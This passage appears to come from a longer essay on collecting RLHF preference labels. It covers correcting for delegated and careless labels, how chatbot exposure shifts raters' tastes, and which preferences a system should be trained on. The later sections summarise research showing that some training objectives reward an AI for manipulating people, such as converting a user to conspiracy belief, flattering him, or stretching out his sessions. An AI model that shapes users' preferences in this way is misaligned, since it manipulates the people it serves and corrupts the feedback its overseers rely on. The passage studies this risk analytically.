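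Survey researchers have had good results with a similar approach. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that survey answers generated by LLMs had biases of 24–86%, and that using human responses to correct the estimates brought the bias below 5%. With a fixed budget, using most of the human responses for this correction worked better than using them to fine-tune the LLM. However, the researchers knew which answers came from an LLM, whereas a developer doesn't know which labels its raters delegated to one.

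### Putting the correction into the reward model

The formula corrects a rate and can't say which labels to change. To train a reward model, a developer could build the mixture into the probability of each label:

P(label favours A) = (1 - π)/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB))) + πq

Here q is the rate at which the AI chooses A for that pair. In the example, training on this formula would give a score gap of 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary formula. Wu's experiment with reversed labels showed that accuracy can fail to reflect such a difference, so the developer should also check the size of the gap.

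*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to preference data. People label some pairs of responses, an AI labels a larger number, and the framework allows people and the AI to have different probabilities of choosing a given response. A developer could use it for data that a company deliberately labelled with AI, but not for labels that annotators secretly delegated to AI.

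### When delegation depends on the rater's view

The 57.5% describes only the labels that raters made themselves. If delegation is related to raters' own preferences, the figure doesn't describe what all the raters would have chosen. For example, raters might delegate the longest and most tedious pairs, and those who do might be the ones who would have picked the shorter answer.

In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1992) call data *contaminated* if errors occur independently of the true answers, and *corrupted* if the errors may depend on them. They show that a researcher who knows only an upper limit on the share of errors can still calculate a range for the true rate. The table applies this to the example, in which 62% of labels favour A and 20% are delegated.

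| What the developer knows about q | Delegation unrelated to preference | Delegation may depend on preference |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses A 80% of the time | 57.5% | 46% to 66% |
| Nothing | 52.5% to 77.5% | 42% to 82% |

If delegation is unrelated to preference, the developer can be sure that most raters prefer A without knowing anything about the AI's choices. But if delegation may depend on preference, even knowing q exactly isn't enough to be sure.

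Horowitz and Manski argue that when the data can't determine a single value, it is more natural to estimate the range of possible values. A reward model needs one score for each answer, but a developer could train one version at each end of the range and see whether the resulting chatbots behave differently. If they don't, the developer doesn't need to determine which value in the range is correct.

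### Correcting inconsistent choices

Random mistakes call for a correction in the opposite direction. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) studied surveys in which people choose between two options, such as political candidates, that differ in several ways at once. They repeated each person's first question at the end, with the positions of the two options swapped. People chose the same option only about 75% of the time, roughly halfway between chance and perfect consistency. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing the repeat.

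Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has one true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ (tau). Two answers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 1 - 2τ(1 - τ)

For 75% agreement, τ is about 15%. The corrected rate is:

p = (observed - τ)/(1 - 2τ)

This is the delegation formula with π equal to 2τ and q equal to one half, as if some raters had chosen by flipping a coin. Correcting for carelessness raises an observed 62% to 67%, while correcting for delegation lowered it to 57.5%. A developer that corrected only for carelessness could therefore inflate a preference that came partly from a chatbot.

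The method requires mistakes to be unrelated to preferences. It also treats every change of mind as a mistake, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, inconsistency can mean that a rater hardly cares which answer wins. If she is nearly indifferent, the correction makes her preference look stronger than it is. Raters may also remember a pair of poems more easily than a table of candidates' policies, and if they do, their second judgment isn't independent of the first.

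### Heavy and light users differ in other ways

Habits are harder to correct for than delegation, because heavy users of AI may have differed from light users to begin with.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that, when people checked labels suggested by an AI, those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. If such people also use chatbots more, a comparison of heavy and light users could mistake a difference in attitude for an effect of use. More than half of the annotators had not answered the survey about their attitudes, and these non-respondents performed like the people who viewed AI more favourably. A developer that studied only the raters who answered its questions about AI could therefore misjudge the whole group.

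Suppose 70% of raters have been exposed to AI. The exposed raters choose headings 61% of the time and the unexposed raters 52%, so the observed rate is 0.7 × 61 + 0.3 × 52, or 58.3%. Without exposure, the rate would be 52% if exposure caused the whole difference, and still 58.3% if it caused none of it. The labels are the same in both cases. At λ = 0.1, a model starting from even odds would use headings 69% of the time if the developer trained it on the lower rate and 97% of the time if the developer trained it on the higher one.

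### When weighting works

More information about the raters can narrow this down. Some raters may write reports for a living and like headings for that reason. Suppose that without AI exposure, report writers would choose headings 60% of the time and other people 50%. Report writers make up 70% of the exposed raters and 20% of the unexposed ones. This difference in occupation accounts for 5 of the 9 points between the groups, which leaves 4 points for exposure.

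Report writers are 55% of all raters but only 20% of the unexposed group. The developer can give the unexposed report writers more weight, so that they count for 55% of that group. The weighted rate is then 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 50%, or 55.5%. This estimates what the whole group would choose if nobody had been exposed.

The estimate is sound only if, among people in the same occupation, AI use is unrelated to what they would have chosen without it. If tidy-minded people both like headings and enjoy chatbots, adjusting for occupation isn't enough, and the developer has to measure tidiness too. Each occupation must also include unexposed people. If every report writer uses AI, weighting can't show what one would choose without it. Similarly, Boeken and colleagues' correction works only if the system's presence gives no further information about the outcome once the measured variables are known,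 and the measurements overlap between the two conditions.

A developer could instead add a term for exposure to the reward model and set it to zero when scoring answers. The term has to measure how exposure changes raters' liking for a feature of the answer, such as headings, because a constant added to every score an exposed rater gives would cancel out of every comparison. Estimating a term for headings also requires the same information about raters as weighting does. If the model leaves out occupation, it will attribute all 9 points to exposure.

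Excluding exposed raters gives 52% in this example, 3.5 points too low for the group as a whole, and discards 70% of the labels. If there were 10,000 labels originally, the typical chance error rises from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. In practice the loss could be far greater, since so few people have never used a language model. Those few may also lack skills the developer needs, such as programming. Excluding raters can also change the majority view, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed inconsistent ones.

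### Assigning exposure at random

The month-long test suggested earlier would assign people to chatbots with different styles. A developer could instead ask a random half of regular users to stop using chatbots for a month, then have both halves label the same pairs.

Assigning people a style measures the effect of an additional month of exposure, while asking them to abstain measures how much of an existing habit fades in a month. Neither design shows how people would label if they had never used AI. For example, if a taste for headings lasts for years, abstainers will label much as before, even if chatbots caused the taste.

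Some people asked to abstain will keep using chatbots. If 30% do, and abstaining would have changed labels by 3 percentage points, the groups will differ by only 2.1 points. Dividing that difference by 0.7, the share who abstained, recovers the 3 points, provided the request affected people's labels only by reducing their AI use. But detecting the smaller difference would take about 8,900 independent labels in each group instead of about 4,400. The adjustment also doesn't correct for the AI writing that abstainers will see in emails and on websites.

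A company could run a larger experiment when it releases a new model, by keeping a random group of users on the old one for a few months. If the old model's score for headings was 0.3, the new one's was 0.5, and users of the new model ended up with log-odds of choosing headings 0.1 higher, the feedback strength β would be 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Because an outside change in fashion would affect both groups, this method would still work if the stable signal moved, unlike Hardt's method of recovering β from successive retraining rounds. The two models should differ mainly in the style under study, though, or the company won't know which difference changed people's labels.

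The developer would also have to allow for uncertainty in its estimate of β. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) gives a way to carry the uncertainty from earlier rounds of retraining into later estimates. This made the margins of error only slightly wider when feedback was mild, and corrected margins that would otherwise have been too narrow when feedback was strong.

An easier option for suggestions on the labelling page is to record each rater's choice before revealing the AI's suggestion. Boeken and colleagues propose a similar procedure in medicine, where doctors say what treatment they would choose before seeing a model's prediction. Medical researchers must still work out what would have happened to the patient under the first choice, but a developer wants only the choice itself, so the first answers already show how often raters choose each response without that suggestion.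 Raters may still learn from suggestions on earlier pairs, as people learned the network's bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

### Following the same people and reusing the same pairs

If the same panel of raters returns in each collection round, a developer can separate changes in people from changes in who it hires. It can also compare raters whose AI use has grown by different amounts. In an invented example, raters who became heavy users went from choosing headings 52% of the time to 60%, while those whose use hardly changed went from 51% to 54%. The heavy users' rate rose by 5 points more. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, that difference is the effect of the extra AI use. But a change of job might have led some raters both to start using AI and to write more reports, which could itself have made them prefer headings.

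Panels also lose members. Kirk and colleagues reached only about a third of the PRISM participants after two years, and people who stay may differ from those who leave. Those who stay also gain practice at labelling, which could by itself change their choices. Adding some new raters in every round would help show how much practice changes them.

A developer should also keep a fixed set of comparison pairs and mix them into each round's work. Models, questions and answers all change between rounds, so any of them could cause a rise in the overall share of headings chosen. If people choose the heading 55% of the time in one round and 60% two rounds later for exactly the same pairs, either the raters, the instructions or the world around them changed, or the difference is due to chance. With 200 pairs and 50 independent labels for each, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.7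 points.

Fixed pairs go out of date. A factual answer from 2023 may now be wrong, and a once distinctive style may look ordinary or old-fashioned. Raters may remember pairs or discuss them with one another. The developer also has to keep the pairs out of its training data, or its models may learn the favoured answers. It could replace a few pairs each round, keeping enough old ones to compare rounds.

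Labels collected before ChatGPT's release come closest to recording the preferences of people without chatbot habits. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* mentions WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset from 2021, as a source of human labels. A developer could ask today's raters to judge pairs of answers from such datasets and compare their choices with the original labels.

The comparison would be informative only if the developer could reproduce the old instructions and find similar raters. Even then, it would measure everything that had changed since 2021, including events, fashions and what people expect of software. The old answers also came from much weaker models, so they can't show what someone in 2021 would have thought of a good answer from 2026. If today's raters agreed closely with the old labels, that would be some evidence that tastes haven't changed much, at least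 for the features those answers contain.

Randomised abstention, panels and fixed pairs are proposed ways to correct for habits, not established practice. Work on preference data has so far dealt with narrower problems. Zhang and colleagues' method scores raters but doesn't produce a corrected rate, and Boeken and colleagues tested their correction on simulated outcomes. Even with a reliable estimate of how chatbots changed people's taste, the developer would still have to decide whether it should remove the change.

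### What to record with each label

A later researcher can't use most of these methods unless the developer recorded the right information when it collected the labels.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Date of each label | Comparing labels before and after a model's release or an outside event |
| Versions of the models that wrote the answers, and of any AI tool raters used | Estimating q, and separating changes in the answers from changes in raters |
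| AI use during the task and outside it, including which products and how often | Estimating π, and comparing raters with different exposure |
| Full instructions and page design, including any suggestions and whether raters could choose a tie | Repeating the task later under the same conditions |
| Rater history: a code for each person, recruitment source, occupation, past labelling work and hours | Weighting, following individuals, and checking for practice or fatigue |
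| Repeated and fixed pairs, with the order in which each rater saw them | Measuring consistency, and comparing rounds |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's concern about strain is a reason to record working conditions too, such as quotas and time spent on distressing material. Otherwise a developer might attribute the effects of strain from work to a new chatbot.

Rilla and colleagues warn that drawing attention to LLMs can make participants suspicious or change how they behave, so questions about AI use should come after raters finish labeling. A developer can give raters less reason to hide their AI use by paying them whether or not they used it, as Xu and Malkin did. Xu and Malkin also told participants in advance that they would record typing and mouse movements.

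Detailed histories could identify individual raters, so a developer may have to publish only broad categories, such as years of AI use, and restrict access to the rest. It should also keep the original labels alongside any corrected ones so that researchers can redo the correction if a better estimate of π or q becomes available.

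## Which preferences to train on when training changes them

Suppose a woman tries a chatbot and dislikes its chatty style. After a year of daily use she likes it, and she picks chatty answers over plain ones when the company asks her to compare them. Even if the company knew its chatbot had caused the change, it would still have to decide whether to treat her new taste as an error to remove or a preference to respect. Changing her label to match her old taste assumes that the old taste was right.

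### Preferences that a system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) offers a framework for this problem, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function to score everything the system does. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

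The woman can score the same chatty answer differently today than she did last year. If no course of action is best under every reward function she could come to have, no one can say what the system should do until someone decides which scores count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which makes him a non-believer again. As a non-believer, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracies at -100. As a believer, he scores them at -100 and 100. If Bob starts as a non-believer and there are three steps, the totals are:

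| Preferences used to score every step | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | -300 |
| Bob's at the time of each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the middle row, the first conspiracy scores −100 because Bob doesn't yet believe in conspiracies, but the next two score 100 each. A system trained on Bob's initial preferences would therefore leave him alone, while one trained on his current or final preferences would turn him into a believer.

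Most people would probably side with the Bob in the first row. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. In Diana's case, it's tempting to side with the later self. A rule based only on the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't match both intuitions. The same scores could also describe the woman and the chatty style.

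### How each objective fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. A system judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making the person easier to please later, but it can keep the person's preferences from changing, a problem they call reward lock-in. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at his first session might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought after he had begun to question them.

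The same objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing after he has come to hate it.

An objective based on current preferences scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. It also rewards a system for changing people so that they give higher scores. For a simple class of problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The objective also assumes that 100 points from Bob after he becomes a believer are worth as much as 100 points from Bob before. Bradley-Terry reward models don't support that assumption,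 because their scores have no natural zero.

Final preferences benefit from hindsight, but using them leaves out everything the person wanted earlier. In Bob's case, a system trained on them would convert him even if there were only one step.

Another objective uses a single reward function that the developer chooses as correct, for example what the person would want if she were fully informed. That works if the developer chooses well, but it leaves open the original problem of how to choose.

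The other four try to restrict influence:

- A system can consider only its next step, so that it gains nothing from changing later preferences. But some influence pays off immediately, as clickbait does, even though it costs the reader's trust later.
- The developer can judge by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary growth, but the would-be poet would still end up miserable.
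- The developer can forbid anything that alters how preferences would otherwise have developed. In most of the examples, the system can then do nothing at all.
- The developer can allow influence only if every reward function the person might have scores the result at least as high as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call the best such policies ParetoUD.

ParetoUD permits some useful influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But ParetoUD doesn't allow the system to show Bob conspiracy theories or nudge Diana.

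Three of these restrictions depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define. It is especially hard to define for a chatbot's style, because every answer has a style. Even plain prose, which a company might treat as the neutral choice, can shape taste.

### Does ordinary training reward influence?

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. A video site that trains on clicks uses each viewer's preferences at the moment of clicking. In RLHF, a rater usually judges an answer after reading all of it, which is close to using final preferences. An answer can then be rated highly because it changed the rater's mind through flattery, an air of authority or leaving out inconvenient facts. If a developer instead learns a user's preferences once and trains a chatbot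 for long conversations on those fixed preferences, the likely failure is lock-in. Retraining may not fix this, since a user who is already locked in may sincerely ask for more of the same.

Short-sighted training isn't a reliable safeguard either. Suppose a company repeatedly retrains a model to predict session length, and always shows users whatever has the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions become accurate enough, the system can behave as if it were planning ahead to maximise session length. The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot developer who chose each release by how often users came back could unintentionally reward influencing users.

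These results show that such failures are possible, not how common or how large they are. Matching real methods to the objectives also takes strong assumptions, including that each person's cognitive state can be inferred from the data and that people change in the same ways. For RLHF, the match also assumes that raters judge each pair unaffected by earlier interactions, which would not hold after long exposure to AI. Without these assumptions, the reward model reflects a mix of different people's preferences at different times. Carroll and colleagues reply that such a mix is unlikely to strike the right balance by accident. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the reward model would reward much influence on people.

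Training on single answers also gives a model little opportunity to learn a year-long plan for changing someone's taste. But the woman could still come to like chatty answers as a side effect of reading them, and the next collection round would record her new taste. A developer could therefore remove every incentive to influence people and still have to decide which taste to train on.

### Replies since 2025

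In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", so developers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her.

Under one limit, inner coherence, the system must not cause too much conflict over time between a person's layers of preference, which run from momentary wants through goals and identity to values. If the woman enjoys chatty answers but also wants to write plainly in her job, the chatbot may be setting her wants against her goals. This limit covers more than which answer she picks, although a developer would have to infer all the layers from what she does and says.

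Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that she not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back. But Kanwal and Tran measure this from her final preferences, so it has the same weakness as the final-preference objective. Once Bob was a believer, he would endorse having become one. His protection would have to come mostly from the separate safeguards they propose against manipulation and false beliefs. Their paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiment.

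Preferences also change when no chatbot is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people they analysed completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in each session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people's later choices depended on fewer facts about the patients, while other people's choices varied without a clear pattern.

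Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by tiredness. A person's choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred. Someone who stops counting a patient's past drinking against him may have decided that doing so is unfair, or may be tired and want to finish the survey. The study's results also pose a problem for any objective based on initial preferences, because which preferences count as initial depends partly on the day the developer asks.

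*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a whole population rather than one user. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the structure of their social ties. In a population, even someone who has never used a chatbot may have picked up the new taste from friends.

### What the labels are for

None of these objectives takes account of why the developer asked for the woman's opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they can extend the designers' own judgement, give evidence about something, or exercise authority on behalf of a population. The role determines how a developer should choose raters, instruct them, check their work and combine their labels, and whether a rater's exposure to AI is a fault.

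In **extension**, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this group because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences" and selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. If the designers want plain answers, the woman's new taste is an error, and they can overrule her. They could find the error by comparing her labels with their own, unless they have spent the same year using the chatbot and changed in the same way.

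The effect of exposure depends on what the labels are evidence of. If they concern a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, shared exposure is harmful because the raters may all repeat the same mistake. With 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all take their answer from one chatbot that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

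If the developer uses the labels as evidence of what the public likes, the woman's new taste belongs in the data, because the public uses chatbots too. The developer then needs raters whose exposure to chatbots matches the public's. Suppose heavy users choose headings 61% of the time and everyone else 52%. If 30% of the public but 80% of the raters are heavy users, the raters will choose headings 59% of the time, compared with 55% for the public. Excluding heavy users from the raters would give 52%, which is too low. A delegated label is still an error, because it records a chatbot's choice as a person's.

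**Authority.** In this role, raters act as a kind of small legislature. Their decision counts because they represent the people affected, and the developer has agreed to respect it even when it disagrees with them. Excluding the woman because a chatbot shaped her taste would take away her say. However, Coyne argues that such a group must be independent of the designers, so a developer can't select raters for agreeing with it. If its chatbot has already persuaded the public to share the developer's view, the developer could get that same agreement from a random sample.

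Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits its raters with decisions that the company itself controlled. A milder version could occur if a company sincerely cited the public's approval of a style that people had learned to like through exposure to its own product.

He recommends separate procedures for different qualities of an answer. Judging factual accuracy requires evidence of facts, judging offensiveness requires evidence of community standards, and deciding whether to take a stance on a political controversy requires authority. He leaves style mostly to the designers, because there is no correct tone and the product is theirs, although raters may know better what customers like. On that view, the company may keep or drop its chatty style, and the woman's label is market research. This seems right for exclamation marks. It is less convincing for flattery,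 which can look like a matter of tone but left people less willing to repair a quarrel in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### How chatbots differ from books and teachers

The woman's earlier liking for plain prose had causes too, perhaps a strict teacher or a newspaper her parents read. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions have long shaped people's desires on purpose, from the moral education that Aristotle recommended to public health campaigns against smoking. They also cite feminist scholars who argue that preferences formed under inequality shouldn't be taken at face value. If every taste has causes, her taste before she first used a chatbot has no special authority. A company that corrected for the chatbot's influence but not the newspaper's would need a reason for treating them differently, and it would be telling an adult that she doesn't really like what she says she likes.

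AI companies' influence on people's preferences differs in degree from that of novelists and broadcasters. A novelist can change how readers think a sentence should sound, but she doesn't collect their verdict on every page, revise the book and send it back to them. A few AI companies do something close to this with very large numbers of people. Broadcasters also watch their ratings, but viewers can usually switch to a channel run by people with other tastes. Chatbot users can switch too, and some seem to have turned against the word "delve", so the companies' influence has limits. The evidence that chatbots have already locked in people's opinions is weak.

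The more specific complaint is that the same company shapes people's tastes and then collects their approval of the result as labels. Hardt's equations showed that such approval can partly reflect the model's own influence. That influence gives the company little reason to override the woman's taste when answering her questions, but it is a reason not to cite her label as independent evidence that the chatty style is better, and not to train everyone else's chatbot on it.

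### Testing whether influence is legitimate

Philosophers have looked for criteria for acceptable influence, often in debates about nudges, small changes in how an institution presents a choice. Carroll and colleagues describe two proposals. Paul and Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement. Pettigrew (2022) objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests asking whether she approves of the nudge both before and after it.

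The woman's change passes the first test and fails the second. So does Bob's, which suggests that the first is too easy. But Diana's exercise also fails the second, as would many lessons that people are later glad to have had. It may be better to ask beforehand whether she would accept a change in her taste. A student who dislikes modern poetry can take a course hoping to learn to like it. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't represent such a wish directly, and they suggest extending it so that people can evaluate changes in their own preferences.

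*Awareness* is a weaker test than it looks. Few people in Yakura and colleagues' picture game noticed the chatbot's choice of words, but people also pick up accents without noticing, and that doesn't wrong them. Knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it either. For example, warning people about biased autocomplete did not keep it from influencing them. Telling the woman what happened and seeing whether she objects is more informative.

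*Reversibility* depends partly on the product. A user can go back to plain answers only if the chatbot still offers them. If the company has trained that style away, raters who would like to reward it can't do so either. A company can keep plain answers available without settling any philosophical question. But even a reversible change can do lasting harm, since a user may lose a friend over a flattering answer before she reconsiders.

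*Endorsement on reflection* means more if she has recent experience of both styles. The company could explain how her taste changed, give her plain answers for a month, and then ask her to choose again. If she still prefers the chatty style, it is harder to call her preference a mere product of habit, though a month of plain answers may not undo the effect of a year of chatty ones. If she goes back to plain answers, the company has learned that her earlier labels depended on what it had been showing her. Like the month-long test suggested earlier, this would need a comparison group, because a month of plain answers can also change her taste.
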